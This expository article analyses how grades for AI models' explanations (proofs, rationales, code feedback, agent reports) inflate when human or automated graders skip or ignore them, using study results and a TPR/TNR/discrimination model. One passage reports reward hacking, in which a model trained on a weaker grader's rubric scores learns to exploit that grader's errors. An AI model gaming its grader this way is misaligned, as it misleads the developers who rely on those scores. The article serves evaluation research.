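# Inflated grades when graders do not read a model's explanation

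## What graders do with an explanation, and how an unread one raises the grade

Developers often ask an AI model to explain its answer, and then grade both. The explanation may be a mathematical proof, the reasons for a multiple-choice answer, feedback on a student's program or an agent's account of what it did on a computer. The grader, a person or another model, can give a high mark without using the explanation. Flawed explanations then pass along with sound ones, and the model looks better than it is.

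The problem is older than AI. Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and writing 1/4. The answer is right, but the working is invalid because the sixes are digits, not common factors. The same method would turn 25/75 into 2/7 instead of 1/3. *When Wrong Answers Receive Top Grades* (Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft, 2011) reports how 202 educators and scientists graded the 16/64 answer on a scale from 0 to 5. When the working was shown, about 32% gave full credit and over 20% gave nothing, with the rest spread almost evenly from 1 to 4. When the same answer came with no working, over 77% gave full credit.

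The graders' reasons for giving full marks are more informative than the spread of marks. Some wrote that the right answer was enough, so they didn't count the working. Others had clearly looked at the working, because they made excuses for it. They gave the student "the benefit of the doubt" and supposed that he had divided correctly but forgotten to strike out the whole numerator and denominator. A few thought it would be unfair to take off points, because a student who shows no working might have used the same bad method and would still get 5 points. A grader could therefore give a 5 whether or not they had studied the working.

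Graders disagreed much less once they saw more of the student's answers. When they also saw 25/75 = 2/7 and 13/39 = 1/9, with digits struck out in the same way, roughly 86% gave the student 5 points or fewer out of 15. Some of the disagreement returned when the task became "simplify the fractions and show all work", and almost 20% of graders scored this student above one who had all three answers right and showed no work. Eisenkraft and Eisenkraft conclude that the graders had never agreed on what the test was for, and they claim no authority for their own view of the right mark. Likewise, a grader who ignores an AI model's explanation makes an error only if the grade is meant to cover the explanation.

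### Which explanations people grade, and what they do with the grades

Proofs are the clearest case because many proof problems have no separate final answer, so the grader has only the explanation to grade. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies the usual arrangement, in which the grader receives a problem and a candidate proof, sometimes with a reference solution (a correct worked answer for comparison) and a marking scheme (a rubric listing what earns or loses marks), and returns a grade from 0 to 7. The prompt for automated graders in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) requires the grader to award points checkpoint by checkpoint, find the equivalent checkpoint when a proof takes another valid route, and give partial credit for correct steps that end in a wrong result.

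None of that is possible without reading, and expert reading is expensive. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares automated with expert grading of university-level proofs, 48 experts put in more than 1,000 hours. Costs like that have pushed much of the work onto automated graders, language models that grade other models' output. (The literature also calls them LLM judges or autograders.)

When a problem has a final answer, getting it right can be weak evidence of sound reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) covers 10,734 reasoning traces from small language models and reports flawed reasoning behind 50 to 69% of correct answers, depending on the model. "Flawed" means below a cut-off on a reasoning score, so the share depends on the cut-off. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites a manual analysis by Mahdavi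 and colleagues of 455 olympiad shortlist problems. When the final answer was right, the full solution was also right 12.5% of the time for OpenAI's o1 and never for DeepSeek R1. Those models are old by now, and current ones probably do better.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, recreated the 16/64 situation on purpose. In one of their tests, a model writes a correct answer with a deliberately flawed rationale, then judges the pair. Agreement between the two steps averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranging from 1.00 for GPT-4o down to chance level for GPT-5. The steps can disagree because the model overlooked the flaw or because it failed to write a flawed rationale, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well these models grade.

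Feedback on code is another kind of explanation. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models commented on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school assignments, and the same models then labeled each comment valid or invalid.

Agents (models that act through software tools) complicate grading further because their explanations are partly reports of events. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent announces a booking, but the outcome that matters is whether the reservation exists in the database. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 runs of computer-using agents and had people label each one a success or a failure. An answer that the agent did not obtain or verify through the environment counted as a failure, even if it was correct. That rule would have settled the argument over 16/64. The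 automated graders they tested shared a lenient bias, accepting failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones.

People act on all these grades. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use graders' pass rates in ablation studies (comparisons of a system with and without some component), capability assessments and release decisions. Application developers use them to decide whether to switch to a new model.

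Grades also serve as rewards in training, where a model can learn to exploit the grader's errors. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on rubric scores from a weaker automated grader and, during training, had a stronger one score its answers to separate medical questions. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the weaker grader's score kept rising to 72%. As Yang and colleagues note, the stronger grader is not ground truth either, but a fixed bias in one grader could not make one score fall while the other rose.

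### Two error rates and what they hide

Suppose that every explanation is either sound or flawed, and that the grader either passes or fails it. (Marks from 0 to 7 fit this scheme once someone fixes a pass mark.) The true positive rate, TPR, is the fraction of sound explanations that the grader passes. The true negative rate, TNR, is the fraction of flawed explanations that the grader fails. Discrimination, also known as Youden's J, combines them:

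J = TPR + TNR − 1

A perfect grader has J = 1, and a grader whose grades carry no information has J = 0. Estimating the rates requires a calibration set, which is a batch of items with trusted grades.

If a fraction x of a model's explanations is sound, the grader's pass rate is

pass rate = x · TPR + (1 − x) · (1 − TNR)

The first term counts sound explanations that pass, and the second counts flawed ones that pass. Solving the equation for x can correct a pass rate after the fact. Collot and colleagues derive from it that when two models differ by Δx in their true share of sound outputs, the grader's pass rates for them differ by J · Δx. A grader with J = 0.5 therefore reduces a 20-point lead to 10 points.

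A grader can have high accuracy but a poor J when little of the feedback it grades is invalid. Most of the graders that Jain and colleagues tested had a TPR above 96%, and their TNR was typically below 25%. Only about 7.5% of the feedback with human labels was invalid, so a grader that passed every comment without reading it would have agreed with the human experts about 92.5% of the time.

### What skipping does to the rates

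We now let the grader skip some explanations. The unread share, u, is the fraction of items the grader grades without using the explanation. The grader gives these items a default grade, which may still depend on something else, such as a correct final answer. For now, we assume that the default grade is always a pass and that the grader skips sound and flawed explanations equally often.

A sound explanation then passes in two ways: the grader skips it, with probability u, or reads it and approves, with probability (1 − u) · TPR. A flawed explanation fails only if the grader both reads it and catches the flaw. Marking the new rates with a prime gives

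TPR′ = (1 − u) · TPR + u

TNR′ = (1 − u) · TNR

J′ = TPR′ + TNR′ − 1 = (1 − u) · J

Discrimination shrinks in exact proportion to how much the grader leaves unread. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) describes the extreme case, an annotator who never looks at the items. Such an annotator is as likely to label a negative item positive as a positive one, so J is zero.

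In an example with invented numbers, a grader with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.80 grades 1,000 explanations, 600 of which are sound.

| | Grader reads everything | Grader skips 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sound explanations that pass (of 600) | 570 | 579 |
| Flawed explanations that pass (of 400) | 80 | 176 |
| Pass rate | 65% | 75.5% |
| TPR | 0.95 | 0.965 |
| TNR | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| J | 0.75 | 0.525 |

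Even the careful reader overshoots the true 60% a little. Skipping adds another 105 passes, and 96 of them go to flawed explanations.

The pass rate rises by u times the share of explanations that a reading grader would have failed, here 0.3 × 35%, or 10.5 points, so weak models gain the most. If only 20% of a model's explanations are sound, the same skipping raises its pass rate from 35% to 54.5%. This model's share of sound explanations is 40 points below that of the model in the table, but the gap in pass rates is 30 points with a reading grader and 21 with one who skips.

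The result depends on both assumptions. If unread items pass only with some probability d, J′ stays the same, but the pass rate moves towards d. Skipping then inflates the grade only when d is higher than the pass rate under full reading, and lowers it when d is lower. The assumption of equal skipping is probably too optimistic. Sun and colleagues found that failed agent runs were markedly longer than successful ones, so a grader who skips long texts would skip more of the flawed ones. If the grader in the example skips 20% of the sound explanations and 45% of the flawed ones, which is still 30% overall, TNR drops to 0.44 and the pass rate reaches 80%.

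### Why a high average does not reveal its cause

Nobody can infer the grader's behaviour from a pass rate of 75.5% alone. The careful reader in the example would give the same pass rate to a model whose explanations are sound 74% of the time, and hardly any of that rate would be inflation.

A calibration set can show that the grade is too high, but not why. Consider a grader who reads every explanation and objects to 80% of the flawed ones and 5% of the sound ones, but drops 30% of those objections, perhaps because the writing is confident. This grader fails 0.7 × 80% = 56% of the flawed explanations and passes 96.5% of the sound ones, the same rates as the grader who skipped 30%. A grader who reads everything but passes the 30% of explanations it cannot follow also has these rates. All three behaviors lower TNR, by the same amount in this simple model. To tell them apart, an investigator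 has to change the text and see whether the grade changes, for instance by swapping in an explanation written for a different problem or by planting a flaw.

Leniency, a tendency to grade above the agreed standard, is thus a name for the result whatever its cause. Which cause is at work matters in practice, because a remedy for one (make the grader read more) could make another worse. Four accounts are in play:

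- The grader skips the explanation and gives the default grade, which is a form of satisficing, or doing just enough work to give an acceptable response instead of the best one.
- The grader reads the explanation but cannot check it, and passes it because no error is visible.
- The grader notices the flaws and marks them too softly, as some teachers did with the struck-out sixes.
- The explanation persuades the grader, so that reading it produces a higher grade than skipping it would have done.

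## The case that human graders skip the explanation

A grader paid per item earns more per hour by reading less. Graders may also have to defend a low grade, while a high one rarely draws a complaint. A grader who wants to finish quickly and avoid trouble therefore has reason to skim the explanation and give a high grade. There is good evidence that people leave a lot of text unread, but the claim that they then give high grades is mostly inference.

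*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the incentive to skip text. The researchers paid people $3 to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of chatbot responses. Each comparison averaged 300 to 350 words, so reading all ten would take 12 to 14 minutes at 250 words a minute. Someone who read half the text would get the same $3 six or seven minutes sooner.

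When rating AI output is a job, the employer may set the pace. In September 2025, the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* described a contract worker who had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within 10 minutes. It also described a time limit that fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which raters had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so even the shorter limit leaves time to read. It leaves less time for fact-checking, but a grader who has no time to verify a claim may still have read it.

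### Satisficing

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that some people take this kind of shortcut, called satisficing, when answering a survey question well requires substantial mental effort. In the weak form, they search their memory incompletely or with a bias, and in the strong form they don't search at all. According to *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions*, a later paper on the theory, the effects of satisficing depend on the respondent's ability and motivation and on the difficulty of the question. A long proof is difficult, few raters have the training to check it, and payment per item gives them little reason to try. If the theory is right, people who grade explanations should satisfice often.

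Graders who skip the explanation may give high or low grades, depending on the shortcut they take. Krosnick described one shortcut as agreeing with whatever the question asserts. An explanation in effect asserts that its answer is right, so a grader who takes this shortcut will pass it. Another is to choose the first option that seems acceptable, which favors the top grade only if the form lists it first. (When an interviewer reads the options aloud, *Response Order Effects* predicts that the last one will benefit, because people still have it in mind.) Other respondents give everything the same rating, which could be high or low, or choose at random, which pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. The theory gives a firm reason to expect less informative grades, but a much weaker reason to expect higher ones.

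### Reasons with nothing in them

In a famous experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues (1978), people seemed to accept a reason without taking in its content. Someone asked to go first at a photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information because everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, 93% agreed.

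With 20 pages to copy, the empty reason no longer raised agreement. It got 24%, the same as no reason, while the real reason got 42%. People evidently did pay attention to the reason when the request was bigger. The groups were also small, some with only 15 people. In a partial replication in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people agreed less often when the reason was something the requester could control, so they must have paid attention to the reason.

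Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) tried a similar comparison with software that recommended meals. Thirty people saw its recommendations with no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one, and the empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. Thirty people in three groups is too few to rule out a moderate difference. A grader loses almost nothing by passing a bad explanation, which makes grading more like the five-page request than the 20-page one. But neither experiment measured grades, and the people at the photocopier had heard the reason. At most, these experiments suggest that some graders give credit for the presence of an explanation.

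### What people look at when they compare responses

To record what people read when they compare chatbot responses, De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people online and had three of them judge each of 1,000 pairs. The prompt and both responses were blurred except under the mouse cursor, and participants could go back to any part before choosing the more helpful response. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, records which words each person uncovered, in what order and for how long.

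A word counted as read if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By this measure, people read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. Readers normally skip words such as "a" and "the", so skipping 45% of the words in the responses doesn't mean ignoring 45% of what they said. The position of the skipped words is better evidence, because people rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response and skipped increasingly more towards the end. Short words occur throughout a text, so this pattern suggests that many people had made up their minds partway through.

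They also skipped more words in the responses they rejected (about 21.7 on average) than in the ones they chose (15.6), even though the rejected responses were slightly shorter. De Langis and colleagues conjecture that people often recognize the worse response early and then stop reading it. If so, the low opinion came before the skipping, whereas the case for inflated grades requires the skipping to come first.

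Participants read less than 10% of the words in only 1.9% of trials, which the researchers discarded. Some of these trials may have been accidental clicks. Ordinary raters may skip more, because the participants knew they had to uncover the text to read it and had instructions to read carefully, and some people in a pilot felt that the small window of legible text helped them focus.

Reading more of the text was not associated with better agreement. Pairs of people who made the same choice had covered 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily make judgments worse. That may be true for judgments of helpfulness, but agreement is a poor measure of accuracy when the text contains an error. Two graders who both stop before the last paragraph of a proof can agree and both miss an error there.

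In 54% of trials, people left a section and returned to it for at least a second. They re-read the response they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials, the rejected one in 25.4% and the prompt in 26.1%. Re-reading was significantly more common among people who agreed with each other. But going back and forth between the two responses, which happened in about 18% of trials, was more common among people who disagreed, and those people also read more slowly. Going back to the text can therefore be a sign of care or of indecision. The study did not assign anyone to re-read, so it can't show that re-reading improves judgment.

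Even a complete record of what someone looked at does not show what they thought of it. In one example from the dataset, an annotator lingered on a statement that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and then chose the response that contained it.

PreferRead cannot test for grade inflation because people had to choose one of two responses. Somebody who skims both still has to pick one, so there is no default grade to give. The study supports the claim that people leave text unread, especially towards the end, but it does not show what grade they would have given a single response.

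### Ratings made faster than people read

The clearest evidence on reading time comes from *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), a study of how far chatbots adjust their expressed beliefs to match the user's. Automated graders estimated how confident each response sounded in a given claim, and people then estimated the same thing.

In this human check, 99 raters made 1,883 annotations on 200 items. They finished 71% of the annotations in less time than it takes to read the item at 250 words a minute, and only 45% of the annotations passed both attention checks (questions that a person who is reading should get right). The median item had about 340 words, which takes about 82 seconds to read, but the median annotator spent 49 seconds on an item. Reading every word in that time would require a speed of over 400 words a minute, with no time left to decide on a number. The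 failed attention checks make skimming a more likely explanation than fast reading, and Botas and colleagues draw the same conclusion. A timer also held raters on each item for a quarter of its estimated reading time.

In a parallel study, raters saw only the user's prompt and judged what the user believed. Their individual ratings correlated at 0.76 with the automated graders' scores, compared with 0.54 when raters also had to read the response. Botas and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the extra reading. They also point out that the prompts, unlike the responses, were designed to express a belief, which also made the prompt-only task easier.

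There is no sign that skimming pushed ratings upwards in the annotations Botas and colleagues kept. After they removed annotations that failed the attention checks or that raters said they hadn't understood, the raters' average estimate differed from the automated one by 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this filter had removed the people who might have inflated the ratings. Of the 1,883 annotations, 673 went into the comparison of individual ratings. Inflation would also be hard to recognize in this task, because a response that sounds confident in a claim isn't better than one that sounds doubtful, so a high rating is no more generous than a low one.

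### Evidence that careless work is uncommon

Older research on paid online workers is more favorable. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied millions of annotations by people who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. Workers who completed at least 100 tasks hardly changed in accuracy from start to finish. Hata and colleagues classed workers as satisficers if they wrote unusually repetitive text that could fit almost any image. About 7% of the workers who described images met this definition, as did about 2% of those who wrote questions.

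They then tested whether people do only as much as they need to. In the experiment, 1,134 workers judged whether short descriptions matched parts of images. Some had to get 96% of the hidden test questions right to have their work accepted and others only 70%, and half of each group could see their own score. The average score was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, and neither the threshold nor its visibility had a significant effect. The strict threshold did make people leave. Of the 267 workers who completed tasks with a strict, visible threshold, 200 stopped once their score fell below it.

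This counts against the idea that paid raters generally do the least they can get away with, but these were very easy tasks. In the earlier data, new workers took about 4.5 seconds to check an answer and experienced ones under 3.4. At that speed, honest work takes little more time than careless work, so satisficing theory would predict few shortcuts here, but not necessarily on a proof that takes half an hour to check. The 7% and 2% also measure repetitive writing, so they can't be used to estimate how often graders skip a text. *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response* (2014), a set of conference slides, cites a study with a much higher estimate, in which between 14% and 46% of survey respondents were unmotivated and inattentive.

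### When more time does not help

If graders skip text because they are in a hurry, giving them more time should help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested different time limits in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a long text, usually a science fiction story of about 5,000 words. Each answer came with a short argument for it and a few supporting quotations from the story. The judges had 90 seconds, far too little to read the story, and earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for each correct answer.

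In pilot rounds, Parrish and colleagues tried time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds after several judges complained that they couldn't read the arguments in a minute. The longer limits barely changed accuracy, and judges were if anything slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. The researchers acknowledge that even two minutes might have been too short.

Most judges in the main study also did not use all the time they had. Their median time was 54 seconds when they had the story and the quotations, and only 57 seconds when they also had the two arguments. Two arguments of the maximum length would take about 40 seconds to read. The three-second difference suggests that many judges barely looked at the arguments, although they may have spent less time searching the story when they had arguments to read.

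If judges did skip the arguments, it seems to have done little harm. In a survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who said they didn't. There was no significant difference in accuracy between those who said they read the arguments and those who said they didn't. Skipping an argument lowers accuracy only if reading it would have helped, and half of these arguments defended a wrong answer.

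Some judges in the survey also skipped the arguments out of distrust rather than to save effort. Of the 91 judges, 21 either ignored the arguments from the start or gave up on them after finding them too misleading. An employer of people who grade AI might even want some of that distrust. A person who skips an explanation because they distrust it has no obvious reason to give it a high grade.

One result does suggest that judges gave credit for text they hadn't read. Compared with judges who saw only the story, judges who saw an argument chose its answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in it, and 4.2 points more often for every extra quotation. People can see how long an argument is and how many quotations it has without reading it. But longer arguments may simply have been more convincing to the judges who did read them.

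### From skipping to a high grade

None of these studies shows that unread explanations receive higher grades than read ones. Showing this would require a record of what each grader read, the grade they gave, and a trusted grade for comparison. De Langis and colleagues recorded what participants read but collected choices instead of grades. Botas and colleagues collected ratings, but neither end of their scale was better than the other. The 2016 study used tasks with almost nothing to read.

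The survey evidence gives little reason to expect that skipping pushes grades up. *The Effects of Satisficing on Survey Response* reports how about 5,000 people answered questions about conspiracy theories, such as whether the government was behind a disaster. Strong satisficers differed significantly from other respondents on three of the four theories, but not in a consistent direction, and the slides describe their answers as "somewhat random". A simple tendency to agree would have produced a clearer pattern.

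The best support comes from the 16/64 problem, where graders gave full marks far more often when they saw no working than when they saw the invalid working. A grader who skips the working likewise has little but the right answer to go on, though they do know that the student wrote some working. If skipping raises grades this way, the effect should be largest when a correct final answer is visible, and smaller for proofs that have none.

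Partial reading may matter more than complete skipping, since PreferRead suggests it is far more common. Suppose a grader reads only the first fraction r of each explanation and passes it unless something in that part looks wrong. If objections are equally likely to arise anywhere in the text, the grader raises only a fraction r of the objections a full reading would produce. TPR and TNR then change exactly as if the grader had skipped a share 1 − r of the explanations entirely, so the earlier formulas hold with u = 1 − r.

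If the careful grader from the earlier example stops reading four-fifths of the way through every text, TNR drops from 0.80 to 0.64, discrimination drops from 0.75 to 0.60 and the pass rate rises from 65% to 72%. This grader hasn't skipped any explanation, so a check that they had opened the text and looked at it would not detect a problem. The loss would be greater if flaws tended to come late in the text, and smaller if they came early.

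The calculation assumes that the grader starts from full marks and deducts for errors. Some marking schemes for proofs instead award points for each step the grader finds. Under such a scheme, stopping early would lower the grade, because the grader can't give points for steps they haven't read.

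## The case that automated graders score without using the explanation

A language model processes all the text in its prompt, so it can't skip an explanation the way a person can. An automated grader can still fail to use an explanation in three ways. The software that assembles the prompt may leave the explanation out, a length limit may cut part of it off, or the whole explanation may be in the prompt but make no difference to the score. Anyone who reads the prompt can see whether the explanation is missing or incomplete, but not whether a complete one affected the score.

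### What reaches the grader

In Inspect, for example, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, default settings determine what a grader receives. According to the framework's documentation page *Model Grading*, the standard prompt contains the original question, a criterion for a correct answer, the evaluated model's final output, and instructions to reason before giving a grade of C (correct) or I (incorrect). It includes the rest of the conversation only if the developer turns on that option.

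These defaults work well when the proof or rationale is in the model's final message. But if an agent explains each step as it works and ends with "Done, the file is fixed," the grader receives only the task and that last sentence. If the grade is supposed to cover the agent's reasoning, even a capable grader will have read none of it. Developers can also write their own prompt template, in which case the grader receives only the fields they include.

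Two other defaults affect the grade without hiding the explanation. Inspect takes the criterion from the dataset's target field, so if a dataset has no targets, the criterion is blank and the grader has no standard for judging the text. If the developer doesn't choose a grader, the evaluated model grades its own output. When the grader's reply contains no recognizable grade, however, Inspect leaves the item unscored and excludes it from the average rather than counting it as a pass.

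An explanation can be truncated before grading begins, because the model that writes it may have an output limit too. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026), a study of how models explain denied requests, limited most of its open models to 400 tokens. About 13% of Granite-4.2-8B's answers reached that limit, compared with at most 1% for any other of these models.

The effect on the grade depends on the kind of text. If the grader deducts marks for errors, cutting off an explanation inflates the grade, just as stopping early does, because the grader doesn't see errors in the missing part. But a proof that stops mid-line looks unfinished, and a grader may fail it for that reason even if the full proof was sound.

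*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026), a study from the company Hosho, measured how much worse graders perform when they don't see some of the relevant material. On seven public benchmarks, it varied only what the grader saw. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its sources did not give enough information to say. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When it also saw the sources, it objected that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

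On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that a source text either supports or fails to support, three graders had a balanced accuracy of 0.565–0.587 without the source and 0.775–0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, so J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Seeing the source therefore raised J from 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59. The most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but every grader did far worse without the source than any of them did with it.

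Kumar and colleagues withheld source material or the task itself but always gave the grader the output to be graded, so their figures don't measure the effect of a missing explanation. The figures do show that a better grader can't compensate when the pipeline leaves out something the grade depends on. Leaving material out doesn't necessarily raise grades. When Kumar and colleagues told the grader what the output had to satisfy, it made 3.59 fewer false complaints per error-free answer, so a grader with a blank criterion may well be too harsh.

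### Favorite numbers

A grader that doesn't use the explanation still has to return a score, and language models pick some numbers more often than others. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) measured this bias in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* by asking five open models to pick a random integer from a grading scale. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B, a model trained for grading, tended to pick the highest numbers. Gemma-2-9B tended to pick numbers at both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended to pick 1. A default grade produced by this bias could therefore be low as easily as high. The bias also shifted considerably when the researchers put the instructions for a grading task before the request.

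Asato and colleagues then used these preferences to correct the models' scores. If a scale has n numbers and the model picks number y with probability P(y) in the random test, the correction is

B(y) = log(1/n) − log P(y)

which is negative for numbers the model prefers and positive for numbers it avoids. During grading, they added a multiple of B(y) to the model's raw score for each number before converting these scores to probabilities.

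On one task, the models rated how similar two sentences were from 0 to 5. Before the correction, Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings, so it looked as if Llama ignored the text. After the correction, which included the task instructions in the random test, the correlation was 0.47. Because the correction is the same for every pair of sentences and contains no information about any of them, Llama must already have been using the sentences, but its bias toward certain numbers had hidden most of the effect.

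The correction was much less effective for ratings of how helpful a chatbot's response was. On a scale from 0 to 4, four of the five models gave most responses a 3, although the most common human rating was 4. The models did not tend to pick 3 in the random test, so the correction made a 3 even more likely. The number a model picks most in that test is thus a poor guide to the grade it gives by default. All five models were fairly small and old, and their prompts asked for a number without any reasoning first.

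### Example verdicts

The prompt can also shift the default. Developers often include a few graded examples to show the standard they want, and the grader may copy the mix of verdicts as well as the standard. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted or rejected short answers to questions about videos by comparing them with correct answers. The test changed only the four examples in the grader's prompt. Two people labeled 200 answers from each of two benchmarks, and another model settled their disagreements.

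On the first benchmark, people accepted 56.5% of the answers. The table shows the grader's acceptance rate, and the TPR and TNR calculated from its counts of wrong verdicts.

| Examples in the prompt | Answers accepted | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (set A) | 55.5% | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (set B) | 55.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
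| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Giving the grader mostly accepted examples raised its acceptance rate by about 30 points, while giving it mostly rejected ones did not lower the rate. Results were similar on the second benchmark, where people accepted 63.5% of the answers and the grader accepted 83.0% with mostly accepted examples and 64.0% with mostly rejected ones.

Skipping answers would produce a similar change. If the grader in the first row passed 60% of the answers without using them, its TPR would be 0.89 and its TNR 0.25, close to the last row. But a grader that used every answer and lowered its pass mark could have the same rates. The experiment therefore shows that the prompt can inflate grades, but it doesn't show that the grader stopped using the answers.

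Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tends to accept answers, which is consistent with the low TNRs that Jain and colleagues found in 14 models. Accepted examples would then strengthen this tendency, while rejected ones would first have to overcome it. Ahmad and colleagues did not record the probabilities that could confirm this. The first benchmark also shows little sign of such a tendency, since with balanced examples the grader accepted slightly fewer answers than people did.

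The result comes from a single set of mostly accepted examples, which also covered a different mix of question types. Runs with only one example in the prompt provide some further support. Their acceptance rate was 5 to 7 points higher when the example was accepted, though the example could also have affected the answers themselves. Ahmad and colleagues didn't try a prompt with only rejected examples, which might have lowered the grades after all.

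### Similar grades for good and bad exam scripts

If a grader ignores the text, good and bad texts should get similar grades. Automated graders have given passing grades to answers with no content. In a more realistic case, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the written exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Candidates write a reasoned judgment on a case, and most of the marks are for reasoning and use of the law. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both graded the three judgments out of 100.

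| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 |

The committee's grades spanned 29 points, while GPT-4o's spanned 5. The committee failed all three judgments and gave each 0 out of 30 for its use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28 out of 30 for the same thing.

A grader that doesn't know Polish procurement law might read a judgment closely and still miss its legal errors. Lack of legal knowledge is a less convincing explanation of the marks for structure, because someone who has never studied law can see that a document is unsigned. The committee gave Bielik's judgment 1 out of 20 for structure because, among other things, it lacked a complete header, signatures and a proper identification of the parties. GPT-4o gave it 15, the same mark it gave GPT-4.1's judgment,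 which got 18 from the committee.

GPT-4o may still have used the text to some extent. It wrote feedback on each judgment, although Karp and colleagues found this feedback superficial. It also put the weakest judgment last, but with only three judgments, a random order would do that one time in three. Karp and colleagues are inconsistent about whether GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis in its prompt. If it did, ignorance of the law is a poor explanation for the 28s. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its marks are weak evidence about current graders.

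### High marks for correctness, and a better question

The study of denied requests shows that a grader can rate nearly every explanation highly on one question while using the same explanations well on another. Arunkumar V had 20 models explain decisions made under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance, public housing, student aid and access to cloud files. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the $100,000 limit and owned a home they could live in, either of which disqualifies a family. A model correctly explained that their assets were too high, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

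Arunkumar V counted an explanation as working if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. After another model extracts the cited facts, a program can check this exactly. To test the extraction, Arunkumar V labeled 200 explanations by hand, and these labels led to the same verdict as the model's on 95% of them.

Three automated graders then each rated 2,800 explanations of requests with more than one possible ground for denial. They saw the case, the rules, the decision and the explanation, and gave three ratings from 1 to 5 in a single reply:

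- whether the reasons in the explanation were true of the case
- whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation named and nothing else
- how good the explanation was overall for the person who was denied.

Arunkumar V compared these ratings with the program's verdicts using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation that works has a higher rating than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

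| Grader | Rated 4 or 5 for correctness | AUROC, correctness | AUROC, outcome | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Neither of the first two columns is good evidence that the graders passed everything without using the text. On average, about 87% of the models' explanations named a reason that had triggered the denial, so a high rating for correctness was usually deserved. A careful grader should also get an AUROC near 0.5 on this question, because a true reason often doesn't help the applicant. A program that checked whether the explanation named a triggering reason got an AUROC of 0.49.

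More worryingly, the correctness ratings hardly tracked correctness. They separated explanations that named a triggering reason from those that didn't with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.56. The program's test differs slightly from the graders', since it gives credit for one triggering reason even if the explanation also cites irrelevant facts. That difference could partly explain the low AUROC, but graders that had checked the reasons carefully would probably have done better.

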